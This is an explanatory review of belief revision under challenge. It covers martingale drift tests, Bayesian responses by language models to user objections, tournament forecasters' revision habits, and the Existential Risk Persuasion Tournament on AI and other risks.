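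The drift test also fails if we divide the cases by who turned out to be right. Hart and Rinott (2022) note in *Posterior Probabilities* that a rational person's probabilities form a martingale over all the ways events might go, but not once we fix the truth. In the coin example, the forecast rises from 25% to 50% to 100% in every case that ends with two heads. Similarly, rational forecasters will drift towards the challengers who prove right and away from those who prove wrong. Separating right from wrong challengers is still essential for measuring judgement once the outcomes are known.

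A revision can show no drift and still be unjustified. A forecaster who copies her challenger and never thinks about the question again will show none. A view adopted out of deference can also become a settled belief. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* cites a report that people's conformity in rating the attractiveness of faces lasts up to three days but not beyond seven, and the test would catch that drift back. In the paper's own experiment, though, 90 minutes of social training with biased feedback shifted people's judgements on a basic visual task for up to six weeks. Anyone who checked for drift in that time could easily have mistaken the shift for learning.

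### Rational forecasts often drift

Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a run of small steps in one direction usually doesn't show that a single forecaster should have moved sooner. Only the average of her possible next forecasts has to equal her present one, and those forecasts needn't be spread evenly around it.

Questions with a deadline are the clearest case. Say a forecaster gives a government a 30% chance of falling before the end of the year, with the same risk every month. If it survives January, she should lower her forecast to about 28%, because there is less time left for it to fall. Her forecast has a 97% chance of dropping to 28% and a 3% chance of jumping to 100%, so the weighted average is still 30%. If the government survives the year, which it does in 70% of cases, she lowers her forecast every month without having made a mistake.

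Like deadlines, existing evidence can make a revision in one direction more likely than in the other. Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president in 2022. The evidence so far favours Macron, so the next piece probably will too. She might go up to 63% if it does and down to 54% if it doesn't. If good news for Macron is twice as likely as bad, these changes balance on average, and she can expect to revise upwards two times out of three.

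A challenger can benefit from this pattern. If he said 10% in January about the government, the forecaster would probably move towards him month after month, and he might take this as proof that she had been slow to listen. Lewis makes a related point with ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90%. An overconfident forecaster puts them all at 99%. Nine happen, so the crowd ends up moving towards him on those nine. He looks like the better forecaster, but his average Brier score is worse, at 0.098 to the crowd's 0.090.

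This objection doesn't apply to the drift test, because the test uses the average change rather than counting how many forecasts went up or down. But the average depends on rare large jumps, and a small sample may not contain any. In 20 independent months of forecasts like the one about the government, there is a 55% chance that no government falls, and a careless analyst would then find a steady downward drift and call it irrational. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their own test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 15 questions that start at 30% and run until they resolve.

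Lewis prefers to check calibration, which is a sound test but requires known outcomes. Events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, whether that was her first forecast or her tenth. If her first forecasts are well calibrated and her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she is probably revising too slowly.

### A challenge as evidence

Disagreement is evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change our confidence in an answer if we know how often people dispute right and wrong answers. Suppose 80% of a language model's answers are right, and users dispute half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, they dispute 10 that are wrong and 8 that are right. A disputed answer is therefore right 8 times in 18, or 44% of the time, even if the user gives no reason.

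The absence of a dispute is also evidence. Users leave 82 answers undisputed, and 72 of those are right, so an undisputed answer is right 88% of the time. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the 44% for disputed answers and the 88% for undisputed ones average to 80%, as the martingale property requires.

If a model is right 80% of the time and users dispute every answer, a disputed answer is still right 80% of the time, so the model has no reason to become less confident. In many tests of language models, the researcher objects to every answer. A model that lowers its confidence after objections, because ordinary users mostly object to mistakes, would lower it too far in such a test, though the same policy might be sensible in ordinary use.

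The right response also depends on how sure the model was beforehand, because an objection strong enough to overturn an uncertain answer can be far too weak to overturn a confident one. The objection in the first example divides the odds that the answer is right by 5. An answer that was 80% likely to be right falls to 44%, while one that was 99% likely falls only to 95%.

Even when a challenge lowers the probability that the model's answer is right to 44%, the model should not always adopt the user's answer. If the question has several options, the remaining 56% is spread across all the others. Suppose users name an alternative whenever they object. If the alternative is correct for 9 of the 10 wrong answers they dispute, it is right in 50% of all disputes, and the model should switch. If it is correct for only 6 of the 10, it is right in 33% of all disputes, and the model should keep its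 answer but express much more doubt.

Repetition adds no information if the user would have repeated himself anyway. A model that divided its odds by 5 again for the repetition would wrongly drop from 44% to 14%.

### Judging by the evidence

These calculations let us judge a revision before the outcome is known. If an objection justifies 44%, then 44% is the right response even when the original answer was correct. This is the warrant standard of Shapira and colleagues, who want a model to weigh the source's credibility, the strength of its evidence and the model's prior knowledge.

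The standard matters most when there are few revisions to judge. Luck doesn't average out in a single conversation, so someone who praises revisions based on their outcomes will sometimes reward giving in to a challenger who happened to be right.

Disputes over how strong the support was can be hard to settle, though, because judges have no record of how often a user disputes right and wrong answers, and they can't measure the strength of an argument. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question and a user offers an argument against it. One judge thinks the argument is three times as likely to come up if the answer is wrong as if it is right, which should lower the model's confidence to 57%. Another thinks it is six times as likely, which should lower it to 40%. Because of this twofold difference, the first judge would see a switch as giving in to the user, and the second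 would see it as a correction.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by specifying the strength of the challenge themselves. Shapira and colleagues did this in some of their tests by stating how often a source had been right before. If the model is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 31%, provided that their errors are independent. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 73%.

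Outside such experiments, researchers can still use outcomes to check the judges. If a judge decides that a set of objections should lower confidence in the disputed answers from 80% to 40%, about 40% of those answers should turn out to be right. If 70% do, the judge has overrated the objections and has probably faulted some models for stubbornness when they were right to hold their position.

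## How well do tournament forecasters revise when nobody is challenging them?

Tournament forecasters who work alone move about 20 percentage points at a time, in response to news and further thought, so a move of that size after an argument may not be due to the argument. The revisions of unchallenged forecasters are the baseline for judging what a challenge adds.

The fullest study of these forecasters, by Atanasov and colleagues, used four seasons of data from the Good Judgment Project, from 2011 to 2015. It followed 515 volunteers who could not see anyone else's forecasts. They chose from 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days, and could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. Their pay didn't depend on accuracy, but a leaderboard showed the 50 most accurate people, and the top 2% each season became superforecasters.

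The volunteers made an average of two forecasts on each question they tried, but on most questions they made only one. When they did revise, the average change was 20 points. The study excluded anyone who had revised on fewer than ten questions, so it provides little evidence about people who almost never revise.

### Frequent steps and small steps

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised their forecasts, how much they changed them, and how often they returned to a question and entered the same number again. These restatements made up 19% of the average person's forecasts.

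A surprising event causes both a large revision and a bad score, so on any one set of questions large revisions will tend to go with poor accuracy, even if everyone is equally skilled. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured revision habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times with new splits.

Forecasters' revision habits were very stable. The correlation between the two halves was 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for restatement and 0.79 for size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. An organisation can therefore learn how a new forecaster revises before any of her questions resolve.

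Both frequency and size predicted accuracy. The table splits the volunteers separately at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median size (19 points). The Brier scores use the 0 to 2 scale.

| Typical revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
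| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Calibration error is the part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't, with higher values being better. The best group's score is 0.14 better than the worst group's, and about 0.12 of that comes from discrimination. So the people who made small, frequent revisions scored better mainly because they were much better at telling which events would happen.

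How often people restated a forecast mattered less. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who almost never did so had an expected Brier score of 0.35, compared with 0.37 for someone who did so 37% of the time. People who restated often were no more likely to make small revisions, so whether people revise and how far they revise seem to be separate habits.

Superforecasters moved 11 points on average and made 5.1 forecasts per question. By then they had all been trained and were working in teams, so comparing them with the 515 volunteers doesn't isolate skill. Among the superforecasters, small revisions predicted accuracy about as strongly as they did among the volunteers. The link between frequent forecasting and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance.

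The evidence linking small revisions to accuracy comes mostly from one kind of question. About 73% of the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline and ended with no change. A forecast that gradually falls towards zero does well on those. On the remaining questions, the association between small revisions and accuracy was about a third as strong, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

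### What small steps signal

A forecaster can make small revisions because she is cautious or because her first forecast needed little correction. To separate these explanations, Atanasov and colleagues scored first and last forecasts separately. People who made small revisions had a clear advantage on their first forecasts and a much smaller one on their last. Frequent revisers started out no better than anyone else but finished well ahead.

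We would expect the first result if people revise sensibly. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has an expected movement (the sum of the squared changes in her forecast, through to the outcome) of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who starts at 50%. Someone who knows enough to start near the correct end of the scale should therefore move less.

Forecasters who made frequent revisions logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Those who made small revisions read no more news than others, but they scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning.

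The project also ran an experiment, randomly assigning about half the volunteers to an hour of training each season. Trained forecasters' revisions averaged 19 points, compared with 22 for untrained forecasters, although the course never recommended small revisions in general. The researchers estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's benefit, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%. That estimate is hard to interpret because the course taught people to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. If that improved their first forecasts, the smaller revisions may have been only a by-product.

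### Would smaller steps have helped?

The simulation described earlier, which shrank or stretched everyone's revisions and rescored their last forecasts, suggests that smaller revisions would have made the forecasts less accurate. Shrinking revisions worsened scores by up to 4%, while stretching them by 20% to 30% improved scores by about 0.3%. Even the people who already made small revisions would have gained slightly from larger ones. Of all the volunteers, 65% would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

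The difference between forecasters is much larger than that 0.3%. Forecasters who took small steps had an average Brier score of 0.22 on their last forecasts, against 0.29 for those who took large ones. An employer would therefore gain far more accuracy by picking forecasters who take small steps than by adjusting anyone's revisions afterwards, but would lose accuracy by ordering the others to take small steps too.

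Shrinking may have hurt more than stretching helped partly because many questions are nearly settled by the time of the last forecast. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 95% as an event becomes almost certain, and it happens. Shrinking her revision by 30% leaves her at 81.5% and raises her penalty from 0.0025 to 0.034 on the 0 to 1 scale. Stretching it would take her above 100%, but the researchers capped forecasts there, so her penalty can fall by only 0.0025.

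### Too little movement and too much

By this measure, the forecasters underreacted slightly. Yet they also failed the test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin used that test on data from the same project and found 20% too much movement. When Atanasov and colleagues applied it to their own volunteers, those who took large steps had an average excess movement of 0.074 per question, compared with 0.006 for those who took small steps.

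The two results are compatible because the simulation depends only on where a forecaster starts and finishes, while the movement test counts every step in between. A forecaster might start at 50%, go to 70% because of a rumour, and return to 50% when the rumour proves empty. She then sees evidence that justifies 90% but moves only to 80%. Her expected movement, including the final jump to the outcome, is 0.27, which exceeds her initial uncertainty of 0.25, so she has moved too much. But stretching all her revisions by 30% would take her last forecast to 89%, close to the justified 90%, because the two moves caused by the rumour cancel out. She has responded too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, as people did in the research by Augenblick and colleagues.

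Forecasts that moved away and then back are unlikely to be the main explanation, though. The average volunteer revised only once per question, and frequent revisers had less excess movement than infrequent ones (0.024 against 0.044).

An overconfident first forecast can produce both results with a single revision. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance when the evidence supports 30%, then revises to 20%. Her expected movement is 0.23, against an initial uncertainty of 0.09. A larger revision would still have brought her closer to 30%. Most of her excess movement comes from the revision and the rest from the outcome, which surprises her more often than it should. Augenblick and Rabin's data fit this explanation fairly well. When they excluded the outcomes, the forecasters' revisions still contained roughly 30% too much movement.

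Nobody seems to have measured how much each mechanism contributes. This matters when studying challenges because an overconfident forecaster can improve by moving towards 50% after any objection, even one without substance.

### Experts who said in advance how far they would move

It is hard to prove that a forecaster should have revised further in response to news, because people rarely agree on how much the news should count. Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, avoided this problem in the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* by having political experts decide for themselves how much it should count.

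Before the outcome was known, an expert said how confident she was in her own view of the forces at work, and how likely the outcome was if her view was right and if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule uses those numbers to calculate how confident she should be once the outcome is known. Suppose she is 80% confident in her view, and says an event has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. Her confidence should fall to 57% if the event happens and rise to 89% if it doesn't.

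Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the share of the promised change that each group made.

| | Forecast proved wrong | Forecast proved right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

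In the example, a hedgehog would drop only from 80% to about 76% after the event that counted against her, while a fox would drop to about 67%. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs sometimes became more confident instead.

The foxes revised their confidence less than they had said they would, by about the same proportion whether it rose or fell. The expert gives the event a 28% chance of happening, so a fox's expected change in confidence is close to zero. A hedgehog can expect to gain about 4 points of confidence before she knows what will happen, which breaks the martingale property. A test for drift would therefore detect only the hedgehog's error, although both revise less than they said they would.

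Experts may have fallen short partly because they promised to revise their beliefs too much. LeCompte reports that they tended to assign probabilities as if they were entirely right and their rivals simply wrong, and exaggerating that contrast makes the promised revision too large. But exaggeration should make people fall short after good and bad results alike, so it could explain the foxes' 60% but not why hedgehogs revised so much less after bad results than after good ones.

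The experts who didn't revise their beliefs after a failed prediction said that it was right but early, that it had nearly come true, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Any of these can be a fair point. A forecaster who gets the timing wrong, for example, may still have a sound theory. But the hedgehogs were inconsistent, because they excused their own failed predictions as near misses and didn't allow their rivals to do the same.

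Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate such bets, with scorecards that reward people for honouring them. Promises made in advance would also help in studying challenges, since forecasters would have little reason to complain that somebody else had overrated the evidence.

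### A second look

Karvetski (2022), in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*, studied 2,274 people who answered 25 questions on Good Judgment Open between February and September 2021. The study is a less pure baseline for unchallenged revision than the earlier tournament, because participants could read each other's forecasts and comments. They also received weekly tips, including advice to update often.

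People who made one forecast on a question had an average Brier score of 0.46 on the 0 to 2 scale, while those who made two had 0.33. Much of this difference could reflect later information, since a single forecast counts until the question closes. Karvetski therefore compared first forecasts with revised ones that other people entered on the same question on the same day. The revised forecasts were still 23% better, at 0.278 against 0.362. Among people new to the site, revised forecasts were 40% better.

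The same-day comparison removes the advantage of fresher news, but people who return to a question may be more diligent than those who don't. So Karvetski also looked at 1,921 cases in which a person revised their own forecast within 30 days. These revisions improved scores on average, and revisions made on the same day as the original forecast, when there had been little time for news, improved them most.

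The forecasters' comments pointed to several causes. Some had misread the question or entered the wrong number, some did more research, and some read other people's opinions and changed their minds. The study can't show how much each cause contributed. Revised forecasts also varied less between people, which could mean that people understood the questions better or that they had copied each other.

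The same-day gain matters for experiments on challenges because some people whose scores improve after a researcher disputes their forecasts may only have needed a reason to look again. A comparison group should get the same invitation to reconsider, without anyone disagreeing with them.

Question difficulty can also distort comparisons between revised and unrevised forecasts. Suppose nearly everyone gives a secure government a 98% chance of surviving the month, never updates that forecast and scores well. Suppose also that people forecasting a close election revise every week and score badly. Across the two questions, revising would be associated with poor accuracy, even if every revision helped.

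Both tournament studies guard against this by comparing people who answered the same question. Atanasov and colleagues compared each score with everyone else's on that question, and Karvetski averaged within each question before combining the results. Neither method shows how the same person would have scored without revising. People choose when to revise, and are more likely to when their first forecast has begun to look wrong, so the average gain from these revisions probably overstates what they would gain by revising every forecast. Studies of challenges have the same problem if the challengers choose their targets, since people argue most about questions that are hard to predict.

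## Do forecasters who argue with each other end up more accurate?

The Good Judgment Project tested teamwork by randomly assigning volunteers to work in teams, in prediction markets or alone, so they couldn't choose which arguments to join. According to Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters in the teams and markets did about 10% better than those working alone. They also cite a 2014 paper by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues as evidence that forecasters do better when they interact.

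The project didn't choose teammates for their opposing views, though. In 2022, other researchers ran a tournament that paid two camps with very different views to persuade each other. After months of discussion, most of the disagreement remained.

### Why a team might help

Working in a team can make a forecaster more accurate even if nobody persuades her of anything. Suppose she gives a government a 30% chance of falling. A teammate might post a report that a coalition partner has walked out, which she could also have read in a newspaper. She might find the report herself because her teammates expect her to check the question more often. Or a teammate might persuade her that she has misread polls they have both seen. Her forecast improves in all three cases, but only the last involves persuasion. She might also move towards the team's average, which tends to reduce errors even if nobody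 has made a good argument.

Random assignment shows that being in a team helped, but not which of these was responsible. Tetlock and colleagues report that prediction markets helped about as much as teams. Traders can respond to a price without hearing anyone's reasons, so a gain of this size doesn't seem to require persuasion. This evidence is only suggestive, because a market price already combines many people's views and a team member's forecast may not.

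The superforecaster teams are harder to interpret. There were five teams of 12, and in the tournament's second year their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy targets the sponsor had set for the fourth year. People chosen for exceptional scores usually score closer to average the next year, because some of them were lucky, but the superforecasters didn't. Their teammates may have kept them accurate, but extra effort or the flattering title could also explain it. Tetlock and colleagues wanted further experiments on the title's effect.

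A cleaner experiment would give one group of forecasters only the links that a team shared, remind a second group to revisit their questions, and let a third group argue. Comparing the groups' accuracy would show how much the arguments added.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament covered threats to humanity, including artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

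Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and by the end they had written more than 5 million words.

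The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Participants also voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves in 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed such measures in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for topics where the outcome is known too late to score anyone. Reciprocal scoring gives each side a reason to understand the other, but it also rewards forecasters who correctly predict other people's mistakes.

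The largest disagreement was over AI. These are the median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, entirely because the experts' median fell. It moved 55% of the way to the superforecasters' original median, while the superforecasters' median moved slightly away from the experts'. However, medians don't show how far any one person moved, and they can change just because some people leave.

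The convergence also looks smaller on other scales. The experts' figure was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still 8 times at the end. In log odds, the scale on which Bayes' rule adds up evidence, the experts covered only 29% of the distance. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". The narrowing was statistically significant if each forecast counted as independent, but he put little weight on that because so much else was going on during the tournament. For example, the news might have reassured the experts, as AI safety was getting more attention.

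The superforecasters seemed to influence each other. Hadshar reports that the spread of their estimates for when advanced AI will arrive shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) exists. The superforecasters' spread on that question shrank by 42%, while the experts' more than tripled. Only five to nine AI experts answered these questions, so one or two people could have caused the increases. The superforecasters may have converged because they shared good information or because they just settled on a common number, and measuring only agreement within a team wouldn't show which.

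Karger followed the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was one man's opinion, and they made no further progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate revised their forecast. Forgotten facts are easier to settle because both sides can check them.

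### Who should have moved?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

The experts did better on AI, though. The resolved questions included scores on three benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general and academic knowledge) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened, and how much the superforecasters' Brier score would have improved if they had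 moved halfway to the experts. The calculation treats each result as a yes-or-no question whose answer was yes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Halfway | Brier gain from moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% | 0.16 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 0.17 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 0.06 |

If the two groups had met at the midpoint between their forecasts, the superforecasters' average penalty on the three benchmarks would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.63, while the experts' would have risen from 0.50 to 0.63. Copying the experts' forecasts would have lowered the superforecasters' penalty to 0.50. Neither group did well, since both thought that what happened was unlikely.

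These four results don't show that superforecasters should defer to experts. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so one surprise could produce all of them. Four questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information about average accuracy as 1.2 independent questions. These four also stand out because their results were surprising, and a surprising result makes whoever gave it the higher probability look more accurate.

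On the climate questions, moving toward the experts would instead have made the superforecasters less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so moving halfway to the experts would have increased the superforecasters' error from $3.00 to $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, so moving halfway would have increased the superforecasters' error by almost half. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

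Equal accuracy gives both groups a reason to move toward each other. As with estimates of distances, two equally accurate people with unbiased and independent errors should each move halfway to the other's forecast. The institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so a typical participant would have done better to replace her forecasts with the group median, which she could have done without reading any arguments. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

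None of this shows whether people's revisions improved their forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of accuracy from one stage to the next, although the 38 resolved questions would allow it. The most useful comparison would be between the second stage and the third, when the two groups first had to work together. Because news arrived between those stages, the comparison would also need a group that revised on the same dates without meeting the other side.

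The resolved questions also don't show who should have changed their forecasts about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of long-term risk. Karger had thought this might happen. A trend that will stay flat and one that will grow exponentially can look alike at the start, so people who disagree about 2100 may make similar forecasts for 2024.

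### A longer argument about AI

The discussions may have been too shallow to move the forecasters. Karger noted that the tournament took place on an online platform, with no required video calls and no one to guide the disagreements. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more structured approach with 22 people, which it describes in a summary of its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

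Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

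A sceptical group and a concerned group forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

Even the 5-point fall may have had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A researcher who saw only the medians would have credited the sceptics with persuading them. Asking people why they revised is an imperfect check, since they may not know, or may not want to admit, that an opponent changed their mind.

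The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

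The martingale property helps explain why even a good crux can be expected to change forecasts very little. Karger said that the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. For their expected estimate to stay at 0.1%, they should lower it only to about 0.09% in the far more likely case that it doesn't happen. The institute adds that the two sides would probably disagree less already if any single question were likely to bring them much closer.

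Another highly informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, but it can't rule out that they would just follow their peers. A forecaster who ignores her opponents may therefore still be influenced by her own side.

### Were they right to hold firm?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the failure to converge in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants had been updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule. But rational people can listen to an argument for months without changing their forecasts if they had already taken it into account. Many of the experts were already familiar with AI risk, and the superforecasters may have heard the main arguments before they met the experts.

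How much confidence this requires depends on the two forecasts. If a sceptic thinks there is some chance that the concerned group's 25% is the right forecast, her own forecast must be at least 25% multiplied by that chance. If she says 0.10%, she can give the other side at most a 0.4% chance of being right. If she gave it a 5% chance, she would have to say at least 1.25%. The tournament's superforecasters needed less confidence. They said 0.5% and the experts said 6%, so they could have given the experts up to an 8% chance of being right without contradicting themselves.

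Allowing for the chance that the other side is right changes a low forecast by a much larger factor than a high one. A concerned participant at 25% who gives the sceptics a one-in-five chance of being right falls to 20%, which matches the group's actual revision. A sceptic who made the same concession would rise from 0.1% to about 5%. The sceptics' small movement is therefore harder to defend than it looks, particularly as many participants on both sides said they were not claiming to predict distant events with confidence.

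It may be unwise to take very small probabilities literally, as this arithmetic does. In a separate survey that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten examples of events with known low probabilities. Their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower, without any argument about AI. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger's team had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts, whose answers might change less because they are more used to such numbers. But if the format of a question can change answers this much, a change from 0.10% to 0.12% is not meaningful evidence.

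Each side also had reason to distrust the other's record. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved fairly soon, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant decades. The experts knew more about AI but had no comparable record of accurate forecasts. The two groups turned out to be about equally accurate, which weakens the case for dismissing either, at least on short-run questions, but this result came three years too late to affect the tournament.

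In the later project, participants also distrusted whole kinds of argument. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The sceptics doubted that such reasoning predicts much and wanted demonstrations. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Karger saw no evidence that they would have agreed even if they had spent 1,000 hours on it.

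Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. People who disagree about timing in this way can accept much of what the other side says about the dangers without having a reason to revise their forecasts for 2100.

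Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't be proved wrong in their lifetime. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. These believers also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, a mistake that reciprocal scoring penalises.

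The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI progress will be ordinary for a few years and then accelerate. Distant feedback doesn't explain everything, because Karger saw very little convergence even on some short-run questions, which participants knew would resolve within a few years. The two sides disagreed less on many of the short-run questions, though, so they had less room to converge.

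Questions with intermediate deadlines may be more revealing. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, a superforecaster who began with even odds on which group understood AI better should favour the experts by 9 to 1, because they gave that result nine times the probability her group did. If he doesn't, she should be only about 52% confident that her own group understood AI better, because both groups expected that result.

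## When people see others' estimates, who moves, and does it help?

Laboratory experiments on shared opinions are much simpler than the persuasion tournament, which involved months of news and argument. A person makes an estimate, sees what one or more other people said, and answers again, usually within minutes and often without hearing any reasons.

### How a group can improve when nobody knows the answer

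Suppose five people guess how many seats a party will win at the next election. Their guesses are 100, 90, 80, 60 and 45, which average 75. Each person then sees the average and may guess again before the election, in which the party wins 95 seats.

If they all move the same share of the way to the average, the average stays at 75, because the people above it come down by as much in total as the people below it go up. The average can change only if some people move a larger share of the way than others. Say the person at 100 follows politics closely and doesn't move, while the other four move halfway. The average rises to 77.5, which is closer to the truth, although nobody has learned anything new about the election. If instead the person at 45 doesn't move and the other four move halfway, the average falls to 72.

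| | Average guess | Error of the average | Average squared error of the five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses | 75 | 20 | 800 |
| Everyone moves 40% of the way | 75 | 20 | 544 |
| Person at 100 stays, others move halfway | 77.5 | 17.5 | 494 |
| Person at 45 stays, others move halfway | 72 | 23 | 755 |

In the last row, the average squared error of the individual guesses falls even though the group's average gets worse. Moving up reduces the squared error of the person at 60 by more than the total increase for the three people above her, who move down. A study can therefore find that seeing each other's answers made people more accurate on average but did not improve the group's average, or the reverse.

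Repeating the exercise gives the stubborn person more influence. If the others kept moving halfway to each new average, they would all end up at 100 in one case and at 45 in the other. Whether this helps the group depends on whether the people who hold firm have good reason to.

### Do people who know more move less?

In experiments on advice, people whose first answers were more accurate moved less toward other people's answers. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them each question again with another student's answer, which a computer had picked at random from a pool, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The half of the students whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice an average weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33. Two further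 experiments had similar results. In one of them, the better-informed people also gave distant advice about half as much weight as advice close to their own answer (0.17 against 0.33).

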